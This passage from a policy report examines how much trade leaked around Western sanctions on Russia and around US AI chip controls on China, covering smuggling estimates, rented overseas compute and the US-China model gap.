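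Russian buyers may have partly anticipated the embargo. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study from the French research institute CEPII, found that Russian imports of the targeted goods spiked just before the invasion. If Russian factories stockpiled these goods, they would have felt the shortage later than the trade figures suggest.

### Tracking goods by brand

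*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the leakage, tracking goods by brand instead of country of origin. Before the war, a trading company in Ireland sold Russia almost all its imports of one American electronics brand, which were made in China and other Asian countries. After March 2022 the Irish sales almost disappeared, but Russia bought about as much of the brand as before from traders in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and elsewhere. Statistics by country of origin would have recorded these goods as Chinese both before and after the change, and would not have separated the American phones from Huawei's.

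The researchers classified a brand as Western if traders in sanctioning countries had handled more than half of its sales to Russia from 2016 to 2021. They compared direct sales of Western brands, sales of Western brands by traders in neutral countries, and sales of all other goods. Their figures for industrial goods and dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) are below.

| Russian imports of industrial and dual-use goods | March–December 2021 | March–December 2023 | Share of lost direct trade replaced |
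|---|---|---|---|
| Western brands, sold directly | $76.5 billion | $16.8 billion | |
| Western brands, through neutral traders | $3.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 20 percent |
| Neutral brands and unbranded goods | $49.6 billion | $65.4 billion | 26 percent |
| Total | $129.4 billion | $97.4 billion | |

Direct sales of Western brands to Russia fell by about 70 percent across all goods, and by 78 percent in the categories shown here. Sales through intermediaries replaced a fifth of the lost sales in these categories. Other brands replaced another 23 percent for dual-use goods and 39 percent for industrial ones. Russia's total imports of these goods were still a quarter lower than in 2021.

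These figures are in dollars, so higher prices make the replacement look larger than it was. If the Western-branded goods that came through neutral traders cost 25 percent more than before, the $15.2 billion in goods would have cost about $12.2 billion at the old prices, and those traders would have replaced about 15 percent of the lost trade rather than 20 percent.

The researchers estimated the added price using difference-in-differences. They compared Western brands with neutral brands of the same product in the same month, so that a general change in Russian demand for pumps, for example, would not affect the result. The extra cost of Western brands rose from May 2022 and levelled off at about 25 percent in mid-2023. But this comparison leaves out any price increases neutral suppliers made as their Western competitors left. If both kinds of pump doubled in price, the method would show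 no increase.

The brand owners' decisions also affected prices. Unit values (the value of a trade flow divided by its quantity) rose by 34 percent relative to neutral brands where the owner had announced a complete withdrawal from Russia, and by 6 percent where the owner had only paused new investment or carried on as usual. Neutral traders also took over more of the withdrawn brands' sales, which offset part of the effect.

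### Transshipment and new suppliers

The customs records barely cover goods that enter Russia from Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs-free bloc with Russia. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, looked for those goods in European export data. EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose after March 2022, but the increase equalled only about 10 percent of the fall in direct exports to Russia. The share was high for more than 200 narrow product categories. Some of the goods may never have reached the country named on their export papers, because trucks bound for Central Asia can unload in Russia on the way.

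*Dodging Trade Sanctions* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) found that once the war began, countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral countries to export a military good to Russia. Western exports of such goods to the friendly countries also rose, which is consistent with transshipment. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *Third countries as transit points*, a study by Germany's ifo Institute found that 36 percent of the sanctioned goods reaching Russia came through Turkey, 23 percent through China, 16 percent through Hong Kong and 10 percent through the United Arab Emirates.

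Enforcement changed these flows a great deal. Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* that the EU's bans raised trade costs by only 19 percent in 2022 and 2023 because of gaps in the rules. In early 2024 Western governments enforced the bans more strictly and put pressure on the transit countries, and exports fell to 8 percent of their prewar level. An estimate of leakage from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what the same law could achieve a year later.

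In later work, the same group (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) estimated that evasion made Russia's loss of real income 22 percent smaller than it would have been under full enforcement. The loss would have been 55 percent smaller if evasion had cost no more than the longer route, so Western governments had made evasion much more expensive than the detour alone. In the model, closing five transit hubs raises Russia's loss by 22 percent from its actual level, to about 95 percent of the loss under full enforcement. In *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, Funke and Wende (2025) also modelled trade through third countries, but judged the sanctions less effective.

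Most of the replacement trade probably came from new suppliers rather than transshipment. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, tested whether a country that imported more of a sanctioned product from the EU then exported more of the same product to Russia. When imports from the EU rose 1 percent, exports to Russia rose only about 0.02 to 0.03 percent. Ito concluded that countries such as China, India and Turkey had mostly become alternative suppliers. The test can't detect a Western-branded chip that a Hong Kong trader buys from an Asian factory, so it probably understates the leakage of Western technology. But if most of the goods do come from new suppliers, better customs checks in Kazakhstan will not stop them.

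### Why estimates of replacement differ

Emlinger and Lefebvre's main result seems to contradict the brand figures. They compared the volume of Russia's imports in 2021 and 2023 for 4,646 product categories and counted a category as fully replaced if imports from non-sanctioning countries rose by at least as much as imports from sanctioning countries fell. Russia fully replaced 73 percent of the categories of strategic products, the items that matter most for its weapons, and 37 percent of the categories of all sanctioned products.

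| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Dollar value of industrial and dual-use goods, by brand, 2021 to 2023 | 46 percent of lost direct trade replaced |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Volume from any supplier, by category, 2021 to 2023 | 73 percent of strategic categories fully replaced |
| Ito | Dollar value of EU-sanctioned goods from friendly countries | About half of the EU's fall in 2022 offset, and almost all of its fall in 2023 |
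| Egorov and colleagues | All imports of sanctioned products, through 2023 | 27 percent lower |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* | Dollar value of 50 types of war-critical goods | More than half lower for an extended period |

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a replacement. Suppose a factory used to import 100 German bearings, and now gets 20 of them through Turkey and 80 Chinese ones that wear out twice as fast. A researcher who tracks Western brands would find that a fifth of the supply survived, while one who counts all bearings would find no drop, because the count leaves out how long they last.

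Estimates of how much trade Russia replaced also depend on whether they measure dollars or volume, because Russia's new suppliers were cheaper. In 2021, goods from sanctioning countries cost Russia 78 percent more on average than the same category of goods from elsewhere. A buyer who replaced every unit at the lower prices would therefore have replaced only 56 percent of the dollar value (1/1.78).

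Ito compares each year with the one before, so his figures are easy to misread. Friendly countries offset only half of the EU's $20 billion fall in 2022. In 2023 they offset nearly all of the further fall, but they did not make up the shortfall left from 2022.

The newest tracking, by Risinger and Hilgenstock at the Kyiv School of Economics, is harder to reconcile with CEPII's results, because both use the list of high-priority goods that Western governments agreed on. One reason for the difference is that counting the share of categories that were fully replaced gives a cheap connector the same weight as an advanced processor. Suppose imports are fully replaced in seven categories worth $10 million each, but fall by 70 percent in three categories worth $100 million each. Then 70 percent of the categories are fully replaced, but total imports fall by 57 percent, from $370 million to $160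 million.

The two studies also use different records. Risinger and Hilgenstock rely on what other countries report selling to Russia. They have no figures from the United Arab Emirates and only partial ones from Hong Kong, but they think their data cover about 97 percent of the trade. Sellers who fear American penalties have a reason to hide sales, so the true fall may be smaller than they found. Emlinger and Lefebvre also use Russia's own declarations, up to June 2024.

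The 27 percent fall that Egorov and colleagues found is probably the best single estimate for sanctioned goods as a whole through 2023. It includes rerouting and substitution, and they compared sanctioned with unsanctioned products to allow for other effects of the war. Chupilkin and colleagues' totals for industrial and dual-use goods show a similar fall of 25 percent. But Russia's arms industry was expanding fast and would have wanted more of these goods than in 2021, so comparing later imports with that year understates how much the embargo withheld.

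### What the price figures measure

Estimates of how much more Russia pays for imports range from less than 10 percent to 300 percent. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that its import prices rose by 13 percent on average, but by 122 percent for strategic goods from non-sanctioning countries. They compared what Russia paid each country for each product with what other buyers paid that country.

Emlinger and Lefebvre's regressions also split the 122 percent rise into two parts. The sellers' own prices rose by about 45 percent, and the ratio of the price at Russia's border to the price at the seller's border rose by 53 percent (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22). They attribute the second part to freight and insurance, but many strategic goods are small electronic parts that cost little to ship, so some of it may be middlemen's fees or inconsistent paperwork. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general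 rise in sellers' prices to higher profit margins, because the prices of re-exported Western goods had not risen more than those of other goods.

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, examines the prices that individual countries charge Russia. The median price of China's sanctioned exports to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024 (Ma, 2025, *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*), while the price of similar goods that China shipped to other countries rose by 9 percent (Ukrinform, *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*). Russia's price therefore rose by about 72 percent relative to what those countries paid (1.87/1.09). Turkey charged Russia 25 to 55 percent more for sanctioned goods than for its other exports.

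Ball bearings show why spending is a poor measure of supply. China's sales of them to Russia rose by 76 percent in value but fell by 13 percent in volume, so the average price doubled. The price of tapered roller bearings, which carry heavy loads, nearly quadrupled. Emlinger and Lefebvre use tapered roller bearings as an example of successful replacement, and their chart shows Russia spending more on them than before the war. But Russia would have to spend nearly four times as much to get the same number of bearings.

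A unit value is an average, so it can change even when no price does. Suppose Russia buys 80 ordinary bearings from China at $10 each and 20 precision bearings at $60 each, for an average of $20. When German suppliers leave, Russia buys more precision bearings from China, and they become half of the bearings it buys there. The average rises 75 percent, to $35, although neither price has changed. Part of the measured increase in Chinese prices could come from such a shift.

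A change in what Russia buys, or from whom, can also hide a real price increase. CEPII's index of the prices Russia paid rose by 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022. An index that assumes Russia kept buying the same goods from the same countries rose by more than 50 percent during the year, then settled at about 20 percent above its level at the end of 2021. Russia kept its average price down by switching to cheaper suppliers, whose goods were probably of lower quality. False paperwork can also hide price increases. Chupilkin and colleagues found that luxury goods prices had risen by only about 5 percent, perhaps because traders declared low values to stay under the price limit in the EU's rules.

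The choice of comparison makes an even larger difference. The Kyiv researchers calculate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for war-critical goods, a premium of about 300 percent. Yet Russia's premium over the world price, across all its suppliers, was below 50 percent for most of the war. These figures can both be true if China charges its other customers less than the world price. If they pay China $1 for a part, Russia pays $4 and the world average is $3, Russia's premium is 300 percent over China's other customers but 33 percent over the world average. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on such choices, and they make no claim about causes. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, and the overall premium seems to have shrunk recently.

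For most purposes, the best way to tell whether prices really rose is to compare what exporters in one country charge Russia and other buyers for the same product, before and after 2022. This comparison shows a large increase for strategic goods and a modest one for most other goods.

### Scoring the case by each aim

The embargo failed to cut Russia off completely from the technology it covered. Ukrainian authorities regularly find controlled Western parts in Russian weapons, and Hong Kong replaced the sanctioning countries as a supplier of processors to Russia, perhaps by passing on the same Western chips.

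There is little evidence of delay as a separate effect. New supply routes took about two to four months to appear, and the neutral traders' share of Western-brand sales levelled off by mid-2023. Imports settled below the level they would have reached without the embargo, so lost time was not its only effect. None of these studies estimates how much later Russia got any particular weapon or machine.

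The embargo raised Russia's costs. Russia spent about $64 billion on Western-brand goods between March and December 2023, and if a fifth of that was added by the embargo, the extra cost was about $13 billion. Much of this extra money went to foreign sellers and so left Russia, whereas much of the premium on smuggled AI chips stays in China. Western countries also bore costs, but *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) found that the direct cost to French exporters was small overall and fell on a few sectors and firms.

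Chupilkin and colleagues point out that Western governments could collect some of the premium themselves by taxing exports of luxury goods, where they have no reason to withhold technology. A tax equal to the cost of evading a ban would be as expensive for Russian buyers as the ban itself, but the money would go to Western treasuries instead of middlemen.

The evidence that sanctions reduced the quantity of goods Russia gets is stronger than the evidence that they lowered the quality. The value of sanctioned goods reaching Russia fell by about a quarter, and its supply of war-critical ones fell by more than half. Lower quality is mainly inferred from the lower prices that Russia's new suppliers charged before the war. An important exception on quantity is computer-controlled machine tools, the only group of war-critical goods that Russia now imports more of than before. Russia used to buy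 nearly all of these tools from sanctioning countries, which include the world's best makers. It now depends on Chinese tools and pays about four times as much for them as China's other customers do.

### Weapons output and the bill for it

A Western official quoted by Charter97 (2025) said that an 80 percent price rise almost halves what Russia can buy. That is true only if Russia's budget is fixed, and it seems not to have been. When the price of bearings doubled, Russia spent much more on them and bought only 13 percent fewer from China.

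A steep rise in the price of parts may hardly affect the number of weapons produced. If a missile costs $1 million and contains $50,000 of imported electronics, quadrupling the price of the electronics makes the missile 15 percent more expensive, which a government at war can pay. But if a necessary part is unavailable at any price, the factory can't finish the missile. Controls are therefore more likely to reduce output by causing shortages and forcing factories to use unsuitable substitutes than by raising prices.

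Evidence from Russian firms suggests that the sanctions did reduce output. Egorov and colleagues combined the customs records with company accounts, railway shipments and government contracts. Western bans cut output through 2023 by 14 percent at firms that had relied on the banned imports, and competitors and new firms did not make up the difference. The researchers found similar declines among technology companies and along the military supply chain. The affected firms also sold less to the government, and lost more if their suppliers or customers had depended on banned goods.

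Knobel and Firanchuk found a related pattern across Russian industries. When imports fell by 1 percent as a share of production costs, output fell by more than 2 percent within a year. If some imported parts are hard to replace, losing them should reduce output by more than their share of costs. But an industry that is shrinking for other reasons may also import less, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of firms.

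Russia's arms industry can grow despite these losses. If a factory would have doubled its output from 100 shells to 200 without sanctions, and sanctions cut the higher figure by 14 percent, it makes 172. An observer who sees 72 percent growth may conclude that the sanctions failed. Ito sees no sign that Russia's war effort is waning, but sanctions could still have had a substantial effect.

The 14 percent figure is an average across firms that depended on banned imports, many of them civilian firms, and the state can send scarce parts to the weapons it needs most. The figure therefore doesn't measure a fall in the number of missiles or tanks. Researchers also haven't separated the effect of higher prices from that of missing or inferior goods.

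China's supplies probably matter more to Russian weapons output than the remaining leakage of Western goods. A source close to the Russian government said that without Chinese technology "we would not have been able to make a single missile", according to The Moscow Times (2025). That may be an exaggeration, but China's share of Russia's war-critical imports has risen from 25–30 percent before the war to at least 75 percent. Western governments can block a transit route through Turkey or Kazakhstan by threatening the traders who use it, but they have much less control over what Chinese factories make and sell. Simola (2026) thinks that Western governments could still make the sanctions more costly for Russia, but that Ukraine's defence will also depend on continued money and weapons.

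## What the AI chip controls on China have done so far

Nobody has customs records of the restricted AI chips that reach China, whereas researchers who study the sanctions on Russia have records of millions of shipments. Analysts therefore have to estimate the leakage from court cases, interviews with dealers and gaps in trade statistics, and then work out what difference the chips made to Chinese AI.

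### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, from the number of chips diverted from their legal routes and from the number resold in China. The two estimates should be about the same, because a smuggled chip has to be diverted and usually has to be resold.

The diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists reported in 2024 and 2025 involved about 157,000 chips, by the researchers' count, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported.

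Epoch AI lowered this total to allow for false accusations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The allowance for undetected smuggling changes the estimate far more. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the reported cases reached China. The true total would be about 190,000 if investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent. Epoch AI's central guess was 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it estimated that 530,000 H100-equivalents were diverted.

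The resale estimate multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed China had between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20 and one company reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. It also added about a fifth for chips that companies bring in without a dealer. The total was 700,000 chips.

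Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China. About three-quarters of the smuggled compute arrived in 2025. The combined range is narrower than either estimate's range because averaging partly cancels their errors. But both estimates draw on some of the same cases, so their errors may not be independent and the true uncertainty may be wider.

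ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI used parts of the same estimate for its resale figure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's figure also changed a lot after one piece of news, the Supermicro indictment, which raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

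Trade statistics can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on anyone getting caught. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the whole difference was AI servers, and they cost as much per unit of compute as those in the Supermicro case, they came to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This route alone would then account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, which makes that estimate easier to believe.

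The newest figure is larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), a December article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to 1 million chips. Their total computing power would equal that of roughly 1 million H100s if they were all H100s, or 1.9 million H100s if they were all B300s.

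Part of the evidence is that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia.

Some of these are ordinary, unrestricted servers. But the servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At the American price of a B300 server, that would buy about 400,000 H100-equivalents, so smuggling may have continued in 2026 at close to the previous year's rate.

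SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts and Epoch AI's 660,000 are hard to compare because the SemiAnalysis figure includes 2026 and the firm keeps much of its data for paying subscribers. Both could be too low. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, searched six months of government records, counted only the chips named in documents, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

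### What the smuggled chips were worth

If a third of China's compute was smuggled, smuggling raised its total by half, from the two-thirds it would otherwise have had. With the earlier formula and a nine-month doubling time, that increase equals 9 × log2(1.5), or about five months of growth. In that case, Chinese companies had as much compute at the end of 2025 as they would have had around May 2026 without smuggling.

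The result depends heavily on the smuggling estimate. The gain is about three months at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 11 months at the top. Using the seven-month doubling time for the world's total stock of chips lowers the central figure to about four months.

The calculation treats a smuggled chip as equal to a legal one, although smuggled chips are harder to repair and to combine into large clusters. If smuggled chips do half as much useful work, the gain falls from five months to about three. It also falls to about three if buyers would otherwise have replaced half of the smuggled compute by renting compute or buying Huawei's chips. Both are likely to some extent, so five months is probably too high an estimate of smuggling's effect on the compute Chinese companies could use.

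Most of the smuggled chips arrived in 2025, and a lab needs months to install them and train a model. Smuggling can therefore explain little about the Chinese models of early 2025, though it can explain more about those of 2026.

Smuggling put China's compute five months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. How much this weakened the controls depends on how much compute China would have had without them. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.86 million H100-equivalents, of which 0.66 million were smuggled and 1.2 million came from legal imports and its own factories. Suppose it would have had 4 million without controls. Without smuggling, the controls would then have reduced its compute by 2.8 million. Smuggling cancelled 24 percent of that reduction, and the controls still set China back by about ten months. If China would have had only 2.5 million, smuggling cancelled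 about half of the reduction, and the remaining setback was about four months.

The lower figure could be right, because Chinese companies also have less money. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba's annual spending would be less than a quarter of Microsoft's. But Alibaba might have planned to spend more without the controls, because it could have bought the best chips.

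### Chips rented abroad

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Using chips this way was mostly legal until November 2026, and by ChinaTalk's count it was the largest source of Chinese compute.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
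| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk added up known projects, such as a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered projects. A companion article worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million, which supports the overall figure but not the split between sources.

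On these figures, losing the rented chips would set Chinese compute back by about six months, and losing the smuggled ones by about two. Losing both would set it back by more than nine months, which is longer than the two separate delays added together. A government would therefore gain more time from blocking either route if it also blocked the other, because each route supplies a larger share of the remaining chips once the other is closed.

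Chinese companies may find it hard to use rented chips for large training runs because the chips are spread over many sites. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, on the grounds that data takes too long to travel between the data centre and China. That is a weaker objection, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the same building. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may also limit what companies can train there.

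Individual contracts can be large. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report on Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips to customers including ByteDance and Tencent. Tencent is to get 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. If a GB300 performs like a B300, that is about 15,000 H100-equivalents, some 20 times the threshold in the November rule. Garcia Herrero (2026) points out in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia.

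Rented chips also complicate comparisons between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This ratio of about seven to one is based on where the chips are, so a chip in Johor that trains a ByteDance model counts as Malaysian. The ratio therefore overstates the American advantage in compute that companies can use.

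### What stricter enforcement could do

Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever it is. It considers two policies. Under the looser one, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent American chips only through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States enforces its controls on rented compute and smuggling and also withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

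| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter policy | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Without the stricter enforcement, the 2027 multiple in the second scenario would be 6 instead of 12. Leakage and licensed sales would therefore make up about half of the compute available to Chinese companies that year.

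By 2030, the benefit of enforcement depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows, because smuggled and rented chips matter less to a country that can make plenty of its own. If production grows slowly, the stricter policy raises the multiple from 5 to 17, which is worth about 16 months at a nine-month doubling time. If production grows fast, the policy raises the multiple from 3 to 5, which is worth less than seven months.

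Both comparisons assume that Chinese factories grow equally fast under either policy. People who think controls defeat their own purpose would dispute that. If strict enforcement is what makes Chinese production grow fast, the multiple in 2030 would be 5 under either policy. Enforcement would then have gained nothing by 2030, although it would still have given the United States a larger lead in 2027.

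That is the worst case for enforcement, and the evidence on Huawei makes it unlikely. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory, so slow growth is the better guess for the next few years. Rhodium Group expects the United States to follow neither policy consistently, because of rivalries in the White House and fears of Chinese retaliation.

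### The gap between American and Chinese models

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in compute. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood cited a January finding by Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In July, Chhabra estimated the gap at six to nine months. In November, Dan Wang gave the same range in *America and China*, an essay in Freedom Frequency, and put the American advantage in compute at about sevenfold.

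The gap looks smaller when measured by model performance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's March report, *Two Loops* (2026), found that the top American models were still a step ahead on key tests, but that the gap had "narrowed dramatically in 2025". A Stanford study from April, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, said that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Cain's *China has subverted the AI race* (2026) reports ranked third on a leading index of capabilities, behind two American systems.

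These findings are compatible with a seven-month gap. Suppose the best American model scores 80 percent on a test when the best Chinese model scores 60, and the Chinese model needs seven months to reach 80. A year or two later, when the test has become easy, the scores might be 97 and 95. That gap is a tenth as large in points, but the Chinese model might still need seven months to close it. A ranking on the day a lab releases a model also shows that lab at its best, because its rivals' models are older.

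Release dates are also an imperfect measure, because a government or company can change the gap in months by holding back a finished model. For example, a US export control order suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026, and the model did not return until 1 July. The figures in months are still the most useful for judging a delay, and they have stayed between about six and nine.

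At a nine-month doubling time, a sevenfold advantage in compute is a lead of about 25 months. The gap between models is less than a third of that. Part of the difference arises because, as earlier comparisons showed, the compute gap between leading labs is smaller than the gap between the countries. Efficiency and distillation probably explain much of the rest, but analysts disagree about how much each contributes.

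The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation keeps Chinese models close to American ones. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and the institute thinks this steady lag reflects the time a lab needs to copy an American model and release the result. It suggests that without distillation, the American lead might be far larger than seven months. But the lag would also be steady if the two countries progressed independently at the same speed, so the pattern alone can't show that distillation is the cause.

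American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones, a practice called distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts doubt distillation alone explains the narrowing gap, and that they also credit Chinese labs with using their compute more efficiently. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside because distillation is itself a way to save compute.

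The larger compute gap is clearer in how much AI a country can sell. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Low prices and weaker demand also hold down Chinese revenue, so the controls don't account for all of the revenue gap.

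If 25 months of compute correspond to seven months of model progress, the five months of compute that smuggling added correspond to about six weeks of progress. This is a rough average, and the figure could be much higher if the chips went mainly to labs training frontier models. Still, it suggests that smuggling alone can't explain why Chinese models are so close.

The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed in 2025, even though the United States had tightened its controls in October 2023, December 2024 and April 2025. Critics can reasonably cite this as evidence that the controls did little to delay Chinese models, but smuggling was also about three times as high in 2025 as in 2024, and labs were still using chips they had bought under looser rules. The record up to late 2026 is therefore a test of leaky controls and provides little evidence about what stricter ones would do.

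### November 2026 as a partial test

A stricter test of the controls began in November 2026, when the rule on rented compute took effect. At the same time, American AI companies were getting better at blocking distillation, and chip supplies were tightening. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had paused loans for related data centres.

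The first evidence on Chinese labs comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and expected the new limits on compute to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

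Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each model takes a fixed amount of compute, a doubled interval means Moonshot would lose half its supply. By ChinaTalk's figures, rented chips are 36 percent of Chinese compute, and losing that share would stretch the interval only to about nine and a half months. Moonshot may depend on rented chips more than most companies do, or its forecast may be pessimistic. The rule also leaves it some access, since companies can rent below the threshold and officials can grant licences.

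The only delay anyone has observed so far is Z.AI's, and the source blamed it partly on distillation safeguards. The rule on rented compute had been in force for only a week. Its effects on both companies are still forecasts from anonymous people who may want to influence American policy.

Even the delay at Z.AI may overstate the setback. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, based on an earlier model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. The delayed GLM-5.5 was to have about three trillion, so if the company is right, it already has much of the capability that GLM-5.5 was meant to provide.

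Later delays will be harder to interpret, because the loss of compute and the loss of distillation make each other worse. A lab that can't train on an American model's answers has to produce more of its own training data, which takes compute, and a lab with less compute has more reason to train on those answers.

Suppose a lab releases a model every six months. Losing distillation alone would stretch the interval to eight months, losing rented compute alone would stretch it to nine, and losing both would stretch it to 14. Together, the two restrictions would add eight months, three more than the sum of their separate effects. An outsider who sees only the rise from six months to 14 can't tell how much of it came from each restriction alone and how much from their combination.

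Researchers could learn more by comparing labs. The results of a lab that distilled heavily but owned its chips would mostly reflect the safeguards, while those of a lab that rented chips but did its own research would mostly reflect the rule. But labs rarely disclose whether they distill or rent chips. Each also releases only one or two major models a year, so a single failed training run could be mistaken for the effect of a policy.

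Forecasts of the overall gap don't yet show whether tightening the restrictions has widened it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. That is no higher than the top of the range Chhabra gave in July, before either restriction had tightened.

The timing of Moonshot's next releases may help a little to separate the causes. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so many can keep serving them until about mid-February 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and on its usual schedule its next major model is due around January. If that model is late, the safeguards against distillation are more likely to be the cause than the rule on rented compute. If it arrives on time but the one after it is late, the loss of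 compute becomes the better explanation.

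## Which aim makes sense for each input to frontier AI

Limits on rented compute and safeguards against distillation both slow Chinese labs, but an aim that suits one may be unachievable for the other. Closing a customer's account cuts off the rented chips at once, but a provider can't take back answers that a lab has already copied from its model.

An aim is coherent if it is achievable, measurable and useful. It is achievable if the control can meet it despite the leakage officials expect. It is measurable if analysts can compare the result with an estimate of what would have happened without the control. It is useful if meeting it serves the government's stated security purpose. For example, if controls triple the price of chips and a lab still buys just as many, the aim of raising costs was achievable and measurable but not useful for slowing the lab's training.

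A measurement doesn't have to be precise. For example, analysts can check a claim that controls will set Chinese compute back by four to ten months, but they can't check Sullivan's 2022 phrase, "as large of a lead as possible", because it doesn't specify an amount.

Which aim is useful depends on whether a government wants to keep a lead in training, limit how widely the target can deploy AI, or deny it a single dangerous capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a control can serve one of these purposes and fail another. As chips and algorithms improve, any given level of performance gets cheaper, and the same budget buys better performance. Training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. By then the biggest spenders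 had moved on to better models. A leader can therefore stay ahead for years while each capability it discovers spreads to everyone else.

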